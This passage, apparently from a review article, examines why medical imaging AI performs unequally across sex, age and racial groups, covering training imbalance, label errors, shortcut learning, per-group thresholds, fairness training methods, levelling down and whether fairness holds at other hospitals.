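Several causes produce the same pattern of errors, and more than one can operate at once, so researchers can rarely identify the cause from error rates alone. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change one factor, such as the mix of patients in the training data, and see whether the gap grows or shrinks.

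### Too few training cases

A model learns mainly from the patients who make up most of its training data. If disease looks somewhat different in a smaller group, the model will rank that group's patients less accurately.

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise 14 conditions in the NIH chest X-rays. They varied the share of women in the training data from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 points, while keeping the number of images and the number of cases of each disease the same. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

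For both sexes, the AUC was lower when the model had trained only on the other sex. When a sex made up a quarter of the training images, its average AUC was still significantly lower than with balanced training, which gave an AUC about as high as training on that sex alone. The pattern was the same with the Stanford X-rays and with two other network designs. Larrazabal and colleagues measured only AUC, so we can't tell from their results how many cases a clinic would miss at its threshold.

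Researchers later found that imbalance is only part of the explanation. If it were the whole explanation, models would have a higher AUC for whichever sex made up most of the training data. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias?*, did not find this for most of the conditions they tested. Their models detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) better in men in the NIH data, even after training only on women, but better in women in the Stanford data.

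In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) used 35,884 images of skin lesions to build training sets in which they varied the proportions of each sex or age group. The performance gap between the sexes depended mostly on the proportion of each sex in the training data. But the models always performed best on the youngest patients, even when older patients made up most of the training data.

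Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a rule that predicts when a group's share of the training data affects a model's accuracy for that group. They kept the size of the training set fixed and raised each group's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. A model that detects fluid around the lungs was equally accurate for older patients whether or not it had trained on any. A skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none from that source.

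The distance between two groups in the network's internal representation, measured among people with the same diagnosis, helped predict who would benefit from a larger share of the training data. If the network represents sick women and sick men almost identically, it can apply what it learns from one sex to the other. A group's rarity in the original data and the model's initial accuracy on that group were worse predictors, and neither was consistent. Alloula and colleagues also prove that if the two groups' distributions in this representation differ by at most ε (on a scale from 0 to 1), and two training mixes give the same overall accuracy, a group's accuracy can differ between the mixes by at most 2ε. This limit is loose, since an ε of 0.1 still allows a difference of 20 percentage points.

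Their main experiments retrained only the last layer of the network. When they trained the whole network, as Larrazabal and colleagues had done, the effect of a group's share of the training data was up to ten times as large. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. This is also consistent with the earlier result that race-balanced pretraining barely changed the gap in false positive rates, since that experiment changed the data for only one stage of training.

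Simple comparisons of group size with performance are much weaker evidence. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes poor results in patients under 40 to their small share of three X-ray datasets. It relies largely on the F1 score, which falls when disease is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For example, a tool with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an F1 of 0.72 if 30% of patients are ill and 0.39 if 5% are. *FairLLaVA* (2026) tests models that describe X-rays in words. In its Boston data, results were almost always best for Black patients, although there were more than twice as many White patients.

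### Prevalence and severity

If a disease is rarer in one group, a model that can tell the groups apart will learn to give everyone in that group lower scores. This shift doesn't change the ranking within the group. The dispute over underdiagnosis in chest X-rays centred on this shift, which probably also explains much of the gap between women and men in the voice-based screens.

Milder disease has a different effect because it lowers the scores of sick people only. In the earlier example of groups A and B, the score shift cut both sensitivity (to 43%) and the false positive rate, and left the AUC at 0.856. If milder disease lowered just the sick people's scores by 0.4, sensitivity would again be 43%, but the false positive rate would stay at 10% and the AUC would fall to 0.78. A study that reports only sensitivity can't distinguish milder disease from a score shift.

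When researchers have recorded disease severity, they can compare patients whose disease is equally severe. In the London eye-screening data, this comparison showed that severity explained little of DRISTi's and OphtAI's lower sensitivity in Black patients.

### Wrong and missing diagnoses

Errors in the reference standard affect both training and testing. Random errors in the test labels make any tool look less accurate, because correct answers that contradict a wrong label are counted as mistakes. Systematic errors are harder to notice, because the model can learn them and then score well against labels that contain the same errors. This can happen if a questionnaire understates men's depression, or if an algorithm's designers use health costs as a stand-in for illness.

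Weng and colleagues looked for label errors in the chest X-rays. Some patients had more than 100 images, and the software that extracted labels from radiologists' reports tended to label "no change from previous" as "no finding", even when the previous finding was a disease. The researchers therefore used one image per patient, choosing one labelled with the disease if there was one. The AUC was considerably higher than with a randomly chosen image, especially in the NIH data, which they interpret as evidence of widespread label errors.

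The improvement may also have another cause. Their rule limits the comparison group to patients who never had the disease label, while random selection also includes patients who had the disease at some other time. Those patients' X-rays may be harder to tell from diseased ones even if every label is correct.

Diagnoses can also be missing because only some patients have the confirming test. Suppose two groups each include 100 people with cancer, 60 with obvious tumours and 40 with subtle ones. A tool finds 90% of the obvious tumours and half of the subtle ones, so its true sensitivity is 74% in both groups. In the first group, doctors confirm all the obvious cancers and 30 of the subtle ones, so the tool appears to find 69 of 90, or 77%. In the second, doctors do fewer biopsies and confirm only the obvious cancers, so the tool appears to find 54 of 60, or 90%.

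The tool therefore looks better in the group that doctors investigate less. If developers train a new model on these records, it will learn to classify subtle tumours in that group as healthy tissue, and a test against the same records will count those misses as correct answers.

### Disease that is harder to see

Some images contain less information about the disease. A cataract clouds the eye's lens and blurs photographs of the retina, and dense breast tissue can hide a tumour. This makes it harder for the model both to recognise disease and to rule it out, and adding more such images to the training data has limited benefit. Human readers usually have the same trouble, as the London graders did with older patients' eyes. Photographing the same eyes before and after cataract surgery would test this explanation more directly.

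Weng and colleagues tested the idea that breast tissue obscures women's lungs on X-rays and lowers the AUC for women. They cropped out the bottom two-fifths of every image. The AUC fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap between them remained. Cropping is an imprecise test because it also removes part of the lungs. Still, the pneumothorax gap favoured men in one dataset and women in the other, whereas anatomy would be expected to have the same effect in both.

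The skin cancer models that Raumanns and colleagues trained always did worse on older patients, possibly because those patients' images are harder to classify. Older skin may have more harmless growths that resemble cancer, or the cancers themselves may look different. The experiment rules out the mix of ages in the training data as the main cause of the gap, but it doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

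### Cameras, scanners and views

Images from two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the disease, because the groups attend different clinics or because patients in one group are more often too ill to stand for an X-ray. A newer machine may raise every score, as happened with Google's mammography classifier, or a poor camera may blur signs of the disease and lower the AUC.

Weng and colleagues found that the gap between men and women depended more on the test data than on the training data. They trained separate pneumothorax models on the NIH and Stanford X-rays and tested each on both. The large gap appeared only in tests on NIH images, even when the model had trained on Stanford images. They could not tell whether the cause was the images, the labels or the mix of patients at the NIH hospital.

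In Alloula and colleagues' study, networks generally separated images more strongly by how they were taken than by patient demographics. The researchers used this to predict which kind of balancing would help two large radiology models. Balancing the training data by X-ray view or procedure raised average accuracy across groups by two to three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. The study compared only coarse categories, such as white and non-white, so balancing across finer ones might have a larger effect.

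In the 2026 study of 133 imaging models, most of the racial gaps in false positive rates remained after matching for hospital, age and imaging view, so differences in view don't fully explain them.

### Shortcuts, and race in medical images

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) gives the example of a cancer clinic that often photographs moles next to a ruler, while a general clinic doesn't. A model trained on photos from both clinics can learn to associate the ruler with cancer. In another case, a model had learned to associate doctors' pen marks on the skin with malignancy, and it raised 40% more false alarms when the marks were present.

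A model can also use the patient's race or sex as a shortcut. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues showed that neural networks can identify a patient's race from medical images. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* tested whether a network could identify patients' sex from photoacoustic images of the calf, which combine light and sound to show blood vessels and other tissue. The network did so with an AUC of 0.75, about as well as another network diagnosed artery disease in the leg (0.79). The 95% interval for sex was very wide, from 0.52 to 0.94, but the sex classifier also worked on a separate set of healthy volunteers.

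Researchers can test whether a diagnostic model contains information about patients' race or sex by freezing the trained network, replacing its last layer, and training only the new layer to predict that characteristic. If the new layer succeeds, the network contains the information, but the original last layer may not have used it to make diagnoses. Finding out whether it did requires another test, such as changing the characteristic and seeing whether the diagnosis changes, or testing the model where the characteristic no longer predicts disease.

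Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied models that read X-rays and images of skin and eyes. Their data included six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. They conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts. At new hospitals, the models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest. This fits the shortcut explanation, because a link between race and disease in one hospital's records may not hold in another's.

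A shortcut such as a ruler varies between patients within a group, so it can lower the group's AUC, which a shift in the whole group's scores cannot do. Chest drains, for example, are used to treat pneumothorax, so a model that relies on them to detect the condition will miss untreated patients, who most need to be found.

However, using group membership to predict disease isn't always a mistake. If a disease really is more common in older people, a model that recognises their age will estimate their risk more accurately. Whether using age counts as a shortcut depends on why the disease is more common among older people in the data.

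### A correct model with unequal error rates

Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, to work out what a good model should look like under different explanations for the gaps. The model's inputs can be causes of the disease, as when age and weight lead to diabetes, or effects of it, as when a tumour produces a shadow on an X-ray.

How groups can differ depends on whether the model's inputs are causes or effects of the disease. If they are causes, one group may have more risk factors ("covariate shift"), or the same risk factors may lead to disease more often in one group ("outcome shift"). If they are effects, the disease may be more common in one group but look the same in both ("label shift"), or be equally common but look different ("presentation shift"). In all four cases, even the best possible model may perform better in one group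 than in the other.

One of their simulations has two groups of equal size, such as older and younger patients. Half of the first group is ill, compared with a tenth of the second. In both groups, test values follow N(1,1) in sick people and N(−1,1) in healthy people. A model turns the test value into a probability of disease and flags anyone at 50% or more. The table, calculated from these settings, compares the best model that isn't given the patient's group with the best model that is.

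| | Without group: older, younger | With group: older, younger |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 72%, 72% | 84%, 46% |
| False positive rate | 7.7%, 7.7% | 16%, 1.8% |
| Actual disease among people scored at 50% | 70%, 21% | 50%, 50% |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 people | 180, 98 | 159, 70 |

The first model has no gap between the groups in AUC, sensitivity or false positive rate, but its probabilities are wrong for both. For example, a younger patient with a score of 50% has only a 21% chance of being ill. The second model's probabilities are correct and it makes fewer mistakes in both groups, but an audit would find a 38-percentage-point gap in sensitivity.

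Among 1,000 younger people, 100 are ill, and the second model misses 54 of them while the first misses 28, so the second isn't necessarily better for screening. Using a 50% threshold means treating a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which few screening programmes would accept. A lower threshold would find more of the younger people who are ill, but sensitivity would still differ between the two groups.

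An imaging model may behave like a model that is given the patient's group, even when it isn't given that label. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the inputs almost completely reveal group membership, the best model without the group label makes nearly the same predictions as the best model with it. Networks can recognise race and sex in images, so deleting those columns from the data may change very little.

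### Checking an explanation by reweighting

Pfohl and colleagues propose checking whether a suspected difference between groups explains a performance gap. The researcher chooses a variable, such as the diagnosis, and reweights the whole population so that this variable has the same distribution as in the subgroup. Each patient's weight is proportional to their probability of belonging to the subgroup given the variable, which a second model estimates. If the tool performs as well in the reweighted population as in the subgroup, the variable accounts for the gap.

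In the worked example, the first model is correct for 82% of older patients, 90% of younger patients and 86% of patients overall. Reweighting the whole population so that 10% are ill raises the model's overall accuracy to 90%, the same as for younger patients. Prevalence therefore fully explains why the model is more accurate for younger patients.

This procedure tests conditional independence, which here means that among people with the same diagnosis, the model's scores don't depend on group. A researcher can also compare people with the same score and check whether the disease is equally common in both groups. The first model passes the first check but fails the second, with disease frequencies of 70% and 21%.

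A bad model can also pass these checks. Suppose the groups differ only in their risk factors, and the model doesn't use group as an input. Two people with identical risk factors then get identical scores, however poor the model is, so reweighting by risk factors will explain the whole gap in accuracy. But some of that gap may exist only because the developers had too few patients from one group to fit the model well.

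It is also impossible to tell from the data alone how patients were selected. In another of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, 80% of healthy people enter the dataset, but only 50% of sick people in one group and 25% in the other. Among people whose true risk is 20%, the dataset will then show disease in 13.5% of the first group and 7.2% of the second. A model that reproduces these figures will look perfectly calibrated in the dataset but underestimate risk in both groups, more so in the second. Detecting this error requires knowing how patients entered the dataset or testing people who were left out.

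Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting ordinary subgroup results alongside the reweighted ones, and using knowledge of the disease and the clinic to choose the variables for reweighting. Two researchers who disagree about why a group has more recorded disease could therefore both analyse the same figures correctly and reach different conclusions about whether the model is fair.

### Auditing a dataset for shortcuts

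Developers can look for possible shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built for this. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its formal publication in July 2026.

G-AUDIT gives every recorded characteristic two scores. Utility measures how much the characteristic reveals about the diagnosis. Detectability measures how well a network can recover the characteristic from the image, text or table that the diagnostic model will use. A characteristic is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high, because a model can't use a characteristic it can't detect, and one unrelated to the diagnosis doesn't help predict it.

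If older patients have more cancer, a network could guess their age partly by recognising cancer in their images. To avoid this, G-AUDIT trains separate networks on patients with and without the disease.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with these results for some of the characteristics:

| Characteristic | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
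| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.86 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.89 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.11 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.17 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.42 |

The height of an image in pixels can indicate which camera or clinic the image came from, though it has nothing to do with cancer. The network could recover the original height even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions.

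To estimate the possible harm, they added an artificial mark to the images, linked it to cancer about as strongly as height or year was, and trained a model. When they reversed the link in the test images, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since the link is unlikely to reverse completely in a real hospital, and the mark was easier to detect than any real characteristic.

The tool also found that medical specialty was a more likely shortcut than race or sex in two of three tasks that involved recognising stigmatising language in patients' notes. A model that relied on specialty could still produce demographic gaps without using race or sex directly, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in those records were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

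A low G-AUDIT score doesn't show that a model will work equally well for everyone. Skin colour had a utility of zero, which means only that it didn't help to predict cancer in this dataset. If the dataset contained very few images of dark skin, a model could still perform badly on them, and the utility score would not reveal it. The tool also can't examine unrecorded characteristics, and the researchers left out images with missing entries.

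A high score also needs interpretation. Age predicts many cancers for good medical reasons, and the statistics can't distinguish a useful risk factor from an accident of data collection. Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgment to clinicians and other experts, and treat the tool's output as hypotheses to test on the trained model.

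## Can the gaps be reduced, and what does it cost?

The remedy depends on the cause of the gap. If a tool's scores run too high or too low for one group, a service can correct for this by changing that group's threshold. A tool that is worse at ranking the group's patients by risk needs better data or training. Neither remedy helps while the recorded diagnoses are wrong.

### Separate thresholds for each group

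To give two groups the same sensitivity, a service uses stored scores from patients with confirmed disease. For a target of 80%, it sets each group's threshold at the score that 80% of these patients in the group reach. It then checks the thresholds on new patients, because the original patients may have been unusual.

The table shows results for groups A and B from the earlier example, in which the tool ranks people equally well within each group but B's scores are 0.4 lower. In this hypothetical case, 10,000 people from each group attend screening and 1% of them have the disease.

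| Thresholds (A, B) | Sensitivity (A, B) | Cases found (A, B) | False alarms (A, B) | Predictive value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28, 1.28 | 59%, 43% | 59, 43 | 990, 459 | 5.6%, 8.5% |
| 1.28, 0.88 | 59%, 59% | 59, 59 | 990, 990 | 5.6%, 5.6% |
| 1.45, 1.05 | 52%, 52% | 52, 52 | 724, 724 | 6.7%, 6.7% |

Lowering only B's threshold finds 16 more people with the disease and causes 531 more false alarms, or more than 30 for each additional case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the disease and the follow-up test, and net benefit is one way to weigh the additional cases against the false alarms. A service that can't handle more false alarms could instead raise A's threshold and lower B's, as in the last row. The total number of false alarms stays the same and the programme finds two more cases overall, but it misses seven people in group A whom it would have found before.

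Equalising sensitivity has greater drawbacks when the disease is less common in the group with lower scores. In the earlier example, 1.8% of group A and 1% of group B have the disease, and a score of 1.28 means a risk of about 3.9% in either group. If the service lowers B's threshold to 0.88 to equalise sensitivity, it will flag people in B at a risk of 2.2%, while people in A still have to reach 3.9%. The predictive value will be 9.7% in A and 5.6% in B, an example of the conflict between fairness measures described earlier. If the service instead equalises sensitivity by moving both thresholds, keeping the total number of false alarms the same, it will find about three fewer cases overall than with the shared threshold.

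Setting a separate threshold for each group can't improve how accurately the tool ranks people within a group. In the earlier example, the tool ranks people less accurately in group D, and raising sensitivity there to 59% causes about 70 additional false alarms for each additional case detected, about twice as many as in group B. Only 2% of the people flagged in group D will have the disease.

### The dispute over using race

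The case for separate thresholds is strongest when a tool scores some groups higher or lower for no medical reason. Separate thresholds are cheap and need no retraining, and a service can reverse them. Their defenders can also point out that a shared threshold isn't neutral, since even a tool that isn't given a patient's race may score some groups lower.

The main objection to group-specific thresholds is that two people with the same score would get different care because of their race. Medicine has a poor record of adjusting for race. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in plain sight*, criticised clinical formulas that do this. One formula estimated kidney function from a blood test and gave Black patients a higher estimate for the same result, which could delay specialist care. In 2021, American kidney specialists recommended a version without race. Group-specific thresholds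 are meant to correct errors in the tool, but some of these adjustments were also meant as corrections, and a correction can stay in use after the data that justified it are out of date.

The law may also restrict the use of different thresholds for different groups. The Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex or age in American health programmes that receive federal money. Britain's Equality Act 2010 allows a service to justify different treatment by age, but generally not by race. A service that wanted to set thresholds by race would have to argue that they remove a disadvantage without creating one. Thresholds by age are probably easier to defend, since screening programmes already use age to decide whom to invite.

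Using a different threshold for each group also requires knowing each patient's group, which is not always possible. According to *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, race was unknown for 15% of patients in the Boston X-ray collection and 28% in the Stanford one. If 28% of the people in group B had no recorded ethnicity and got the shared threshold, B's sensitivity would rise to about 54%, not 59%. People of mixed ethnicity are a harder problem, because any rule for assigning them a threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and they could get a different result at a hospital with another rule.

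Thresholds set on small groups are also unreliable. If a service sets a group's threshold for 80% sensitivity using only 40 patients with the disease, the true sensitivity will miss that target by an average of about 5 percentage points through chance alone. If the group's scores were a tenth of a standard deviation lower than other patients', keeping the shared threshold would reduce its sensitivity by only about 3 points. A separate threshold would therefore tend to miss the target by more, and the service would do better to keep the shared one until it had several hundred cases from the group.

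### Thresholds by X-ray view, age or ward

A service can avoid some of these objections by basing thresholds on how the X-ray was taken. The two main frontal views of the chest are AP, in which the beam enters from the front, and PA, in which it enters from the back. AP is common for very sick patients. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, which covers 112,104 X-rays from the NIH collection, found that AP images had higher odds of several common abnormalities than PA images, even after adjusting for age and sex. This is probably due both to sicker patients and to the geometry of the image.

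The mix of views also differs by race. In the data behind *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 76% of White patients' frontal images were AP, compared with 72% of Asian, 69% of Black and 66% of Hispanic patients' images. A model that gives AP images higher scores will therefore flag White patients somewhat more often. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study by Lotter that set a separate threshold for each view, without using race, and reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis.

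The difference in X-ray views between racial groups seems too small to explain most racial gaps. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30% of healthy patients' AP images and 10% of their PA images, whatever the patient's race. With the shares above, it would flag 25% of healthy White patients and 23% of healthy Hispanic patients. That 2-point gap is much smaller than the typical gap in false positive rates between racial groups in Boston, which was about 12 points. View thresholds would help more at a hospital where the groups differed more in which views were taken.

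Other researchers have adjusted thresholds for clinical groups. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* used separate thresholds for inpatients and outpatients. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* took a commercial tool built for adults and tested it on children. New thresholds improved its performance, especially in younger children. The sample contained few cases of each disease, so the researchers call for further validation in larger groups.

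Some hospitals can't lower a tool's threshold. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* describes a chest X-ray product that scores images from 1 to 100. The manufacturer fixed the threshold at 50, and the researchers could not see scores of 50 or below. A hospital in that position could raise the threshold for one group to reduce false alarms, but could not lower it for another to find more cases.

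### Where more data would help

When a tool ranks patients less accurately in one group, the usual suggestion is to collect more data from that group. The earlier experiments on causes show that this works for some diseases and not others, so developers need a way to predict whether it will help.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes a measure called AEquity for this purpose. The method trains a simple network to compress and reconstruct patients' data, using a sample of less than 10% of the data. The network's error falls as the number of patients grows, quickly at first and then more slowly. The method uses the shape of this learning curve to estimate how many patients a model needs to learn the group well. It reports the base-2 logarithm of that number, so an increase of 1 means twice as many patients.

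The method calculates this value for each group alone and for the groups together, and the comparison leads to one of three recommendations:

- If the combined data are easier to learn than either group's own, the developers should collect equal numbers from both groups.
- If combining the groups makes learning harder than it is for one of them alone, they should concentrate on the group with the higher value.
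- If patients with the same label differ greatly between groups, the label may mean different things in each, and they should consider another.

The researchers tested the last recommendation on the problem Obermeyer and colleagues had found, the use of health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Among patients classed as high-risk by total cost, the values for Black and White patients differed by 0.47, equivalent to a factor of about 1.4 in the number of patients needed. When the researchers used the number of active chronic conditions instead, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They needed only 1,024 patients to see this. The result is useful because more data could not have fixed the cost label.

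For chest X-rays, the researchers report that data collection guided by AEquity reduced the difference in AUC between groups by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding, and did better than balancing the data. These percentages are hard to interpret without the size of the original gap. In the results for Black patients on Medicaid, a 94.5% reduction in bias measured by false discovery rate (100% minus the positive predictive value) amounted to 3.5 percentage points. A 33.3% reduction in bias measured by false negative rate amounted to 19 points, which implies that about 38 points remained. The researchers also took their data from existing public datasets. A hospital would have to find and diagnose new patients, which costs far more, and those patients might differ from the ones it already has.

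Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested the effect of adding training data from a different hospital. They used records from 12 American hospitals with intensive-care units. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its patients, then added 1,000 patients from one of the other hospitals. As a control, they added 1,000 more patients from the same hospital.

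The effects varied greatly between groups. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients in the "Other" category. At another, accuracy improved overall and for White patients, but sometimes fell sharply for Black and "Other" patients, even when the new data came from the same hospital. Tan and colleagues tried to predict which data would help a group. With their main model, they could not do so from the group's share of the new data, its number of patients, or its similarity to the hospital's own patients.

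Part of this unpredictability is probably noise. "Other" patients made up about 5% of the first hospital's records, so a test set of 400 would include about 20 of them. One more error would then lower the tool's accuracy for them by 5 percentage points. The researchers averaged over five rounds of testing, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

They did find one strong predictor, which they call mean discrepancy. This is the difference between the share of patients the model predicts will have the outcome and the share who actually have it. Adding a source that reduced this difference in a group usually improved accuracy for that group. The relationship is partly arithmetic, because the discrepancy can never be larger than the error rate. To use this predictor, a hospital also needs outcome data for enough patients in the group, which it may not have.

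Tan and colleagues then recalibrated the models, adjusting the predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies in 200 further patients. They conclude that combining data selection with recalibration worked best, but their table supports this less clearly than they suggest. With the worst choice of additional data, recalibration turned an average loss of 3.4 points for White patients into a gain of 1.2, but the loss grew from 4.1 to 5.9 points for Black patients and from 3.4 to 13.0 for "Other" patients. This may be because a correction fitted to 200 people mostly reflects the largest group among them.

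Developers can also generate artificial images for training. Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that training with synthetic X-rays improved accuracy and significantly reduced disparities between demographic groups (*Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*). However, the generator has to learn from real patients' X-rays, so it is unlikely to produce forms of a disease that are missing from them.

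### Changing how the model learns

Other methods keep the data and change the training. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a group that makes up 10% of the patients has a tenth of the influence. Reweighting increases that influence by giving errors on the group's patients more weight. With 900 White and 100 Black patients, for example, each Black patient could count nine times, which would give the two groups equal weight. Reweighting adds no new information, and the model may memorise the few patients who count most.

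Worst-group training goes further. At each stage the model concentrates on whichever group currently has the largest error, which amounts to choosing the model whose worst group does best:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average error in g)

In a third approach, called adversarial training, developers try to remove demographic information from the model. They attach a small second network and train it to predict the patient's sex or race from the features the main network has extracted. At the same time, they train the main network to detect the disease while making that prediction harder.

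*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) compared nine such methods. Those designed to help the worst-off group did no better than balancing the data. Balancing is also much easier, so it makes sense to try it first.

### The 2026 pneumonia experiment

Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, combined balanced sampling with adversarial training in a model that detects pneumonia. They set aside 1,000 of their 26,684 chest X-rays for testing, 250 with pneumonia and 250 without from each sex. Each training batch contained equal numbers of men and women with and without pneumonia. They trained each version of the model five times and averaged the predictions. Each version used one threshold for both sexes, chosen on separate images to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity.

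| | Men: before, after | Women: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.882, 0.878 | 0.837, 0.851 |
| Sensitivity | 82.0%, 86.0% | 80.0%, 80.4% |
| Specificity | 78.0%, 74.8% | 70.7%, 72.3% |
| Pneumonia cases found, of 250 | 205, 215 | 200, 201 |
| False alarms, of 250 | 55, 63 | 73, 69 |

The specificity gap shrank from 7.3 to 2.5 points, but about two thirds of the reduction came from more false alarms in men. The sensitivity gap grew from 2.0 to 5.6 points, because the corrected model found ten more men with pneumonia and only one more woman. A service concerned mainly with missed pneumonia could reasonably call the corrected model less equal than the original. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't fairer for every clinical purpose.

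However, neither sex is clearly worse off. Men had eight more false alarms and ten more detected cases, as would happen with a lower threshold. Women had slightly fewer false alarms and slightly more detected cases. Most of the change in ranking was also a real improvement for women, whose AUC rose by 0.014 while men's fell by 0.004.

These changes are small relative to the uncertainty in a test of this size. After the correction, the 95% interval for the sensitivity gap runs from 0.6 points in women's favour to 12.2 points in men's. Adversarial training alone reduced the AUC gap to 0.003, compared with 0.027 for balanced sampling alone and 0.026 for the combination. Haupt and colleagues therefore credit adversarial training, but the three intervals overlap almost completely. The study used a single dataset, so it can't show whether the correction would work at another hospital.

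### Levelling down

A gap can close because the worse-served group does better or because the better-served group does worse. Suppose a tool finds 90 of 100 cancers in one group and 75 of 100 in another. Developers try two corrections:

| | Cancers found, first group | Cancers found, second group | Gap | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 75 | 15 points | 165 |
| Correction 1 | 74 | 73 | 1 point | 147 |
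| Correction 2 | 91 | 82 | 9 points | 173 |

If false alarms stay the same, the first correction is an example of levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making results worse for every group. It misses 18 more cancers than the original, including two in the group it was supposed to help. Yet an audit that measured only the gap would rank it above the second correction, which finds seven more cancers in that group.

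In *Leveling down in computer vision*, Zietlow and colleagues (2022) found that existing fairness methods narrowed gaps between groups by making image classifiers worse for every group, and most of all for the groups they had served best. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* also found that the methods that equalised performance did so by worsening it in every group. There doesn't seem to be a published count of how often fairness methods do this.

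Studies of newer methods report better results, but often in a form that makes levelling down hard to rule out. *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification* (Shoby, Palmer and Kurian, 2026) describes a method that penalises a network for concentrating its evidence for disease in a few internal units, since those units often also respond to age and sex. The method doesn't need to know any patient's group. On skin images, the sensitivity gap fell from 10.8 to 0.9 points between age groups and from 12.0 to 0.7 points between men and women, while the overall AUC rose slightly. On glaucoma scans, the racial gap in false positive rates fell from 15.7 to 10.7 points, but the gap between men and women grew and the AUC fell from 0.847 to 0.817.

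Shoby and colleagues publish only the differences between groups, not each group's own rates. On the skin images, the gap between the sexes might have narrowed because sensitivity rose in the sex where it was lower, or because it fell in the other. The rise in overall AUC makes widespread harm less likely, but sensitivity at the threshold could still have fallen. For glaucoma, where the ranking became worse overall, reducing the gaps probably made results worse for at least some patients.

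A method by Zhang, Dunn, Naseem and Kim uses demographic data in training but not in the clinic. According to Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026), it reduced the sensitivity gap between groups defined by several characteristics from 50 to 26 percentage points for skin cancer and from 41 to 31 for glaucoma. The AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.97 for skin cancer and from 0.71 to 0.72 for glaucoma. If these gains are confirmed, making a tool fairer needn't make it less accurate, although a gap of 26 points is still very large.

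The remedy for levelling down is to publish sensitivity and the false positive rate for every group before and after the correction. Haupt and colleagues published these figures, so readers can see how the correction affected men.

### Do corrected models stay fair at another hospital?

The 2024 study of demographic shortcuts by Yang and colleagues is the best-known test of this. An earlier version, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), compares ordinary training with five alternatives, including reweighting, worst-group training and adversarial training. It describes 3,456 models trained on the Boston X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients.

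In Boston, models trained in the ordinary way missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Worst-group and adversarial training could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. However, for the label "no finding", the models with the smallest gaps in error rates tended to have the largest differences between groups in calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual outcomes.

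The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but the same wasn't true of fairness. In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation ranged from almost perfect, for fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, to moderately negative, for collapsed lungs with patients grouped by sex and race.

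A gap can appear when a model is used at a new hospital. At Stanford, where one model was trained, it wrongly classified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 higher for men, which left women's rate 3.2 points above men's.

There is less evidence for race than for age or sex. Four of the six X-ray collections in the study don't record race, so the researchers could use only the other two, from Boston and Stanford, to test whether racial fairness carried over from one collection to another.

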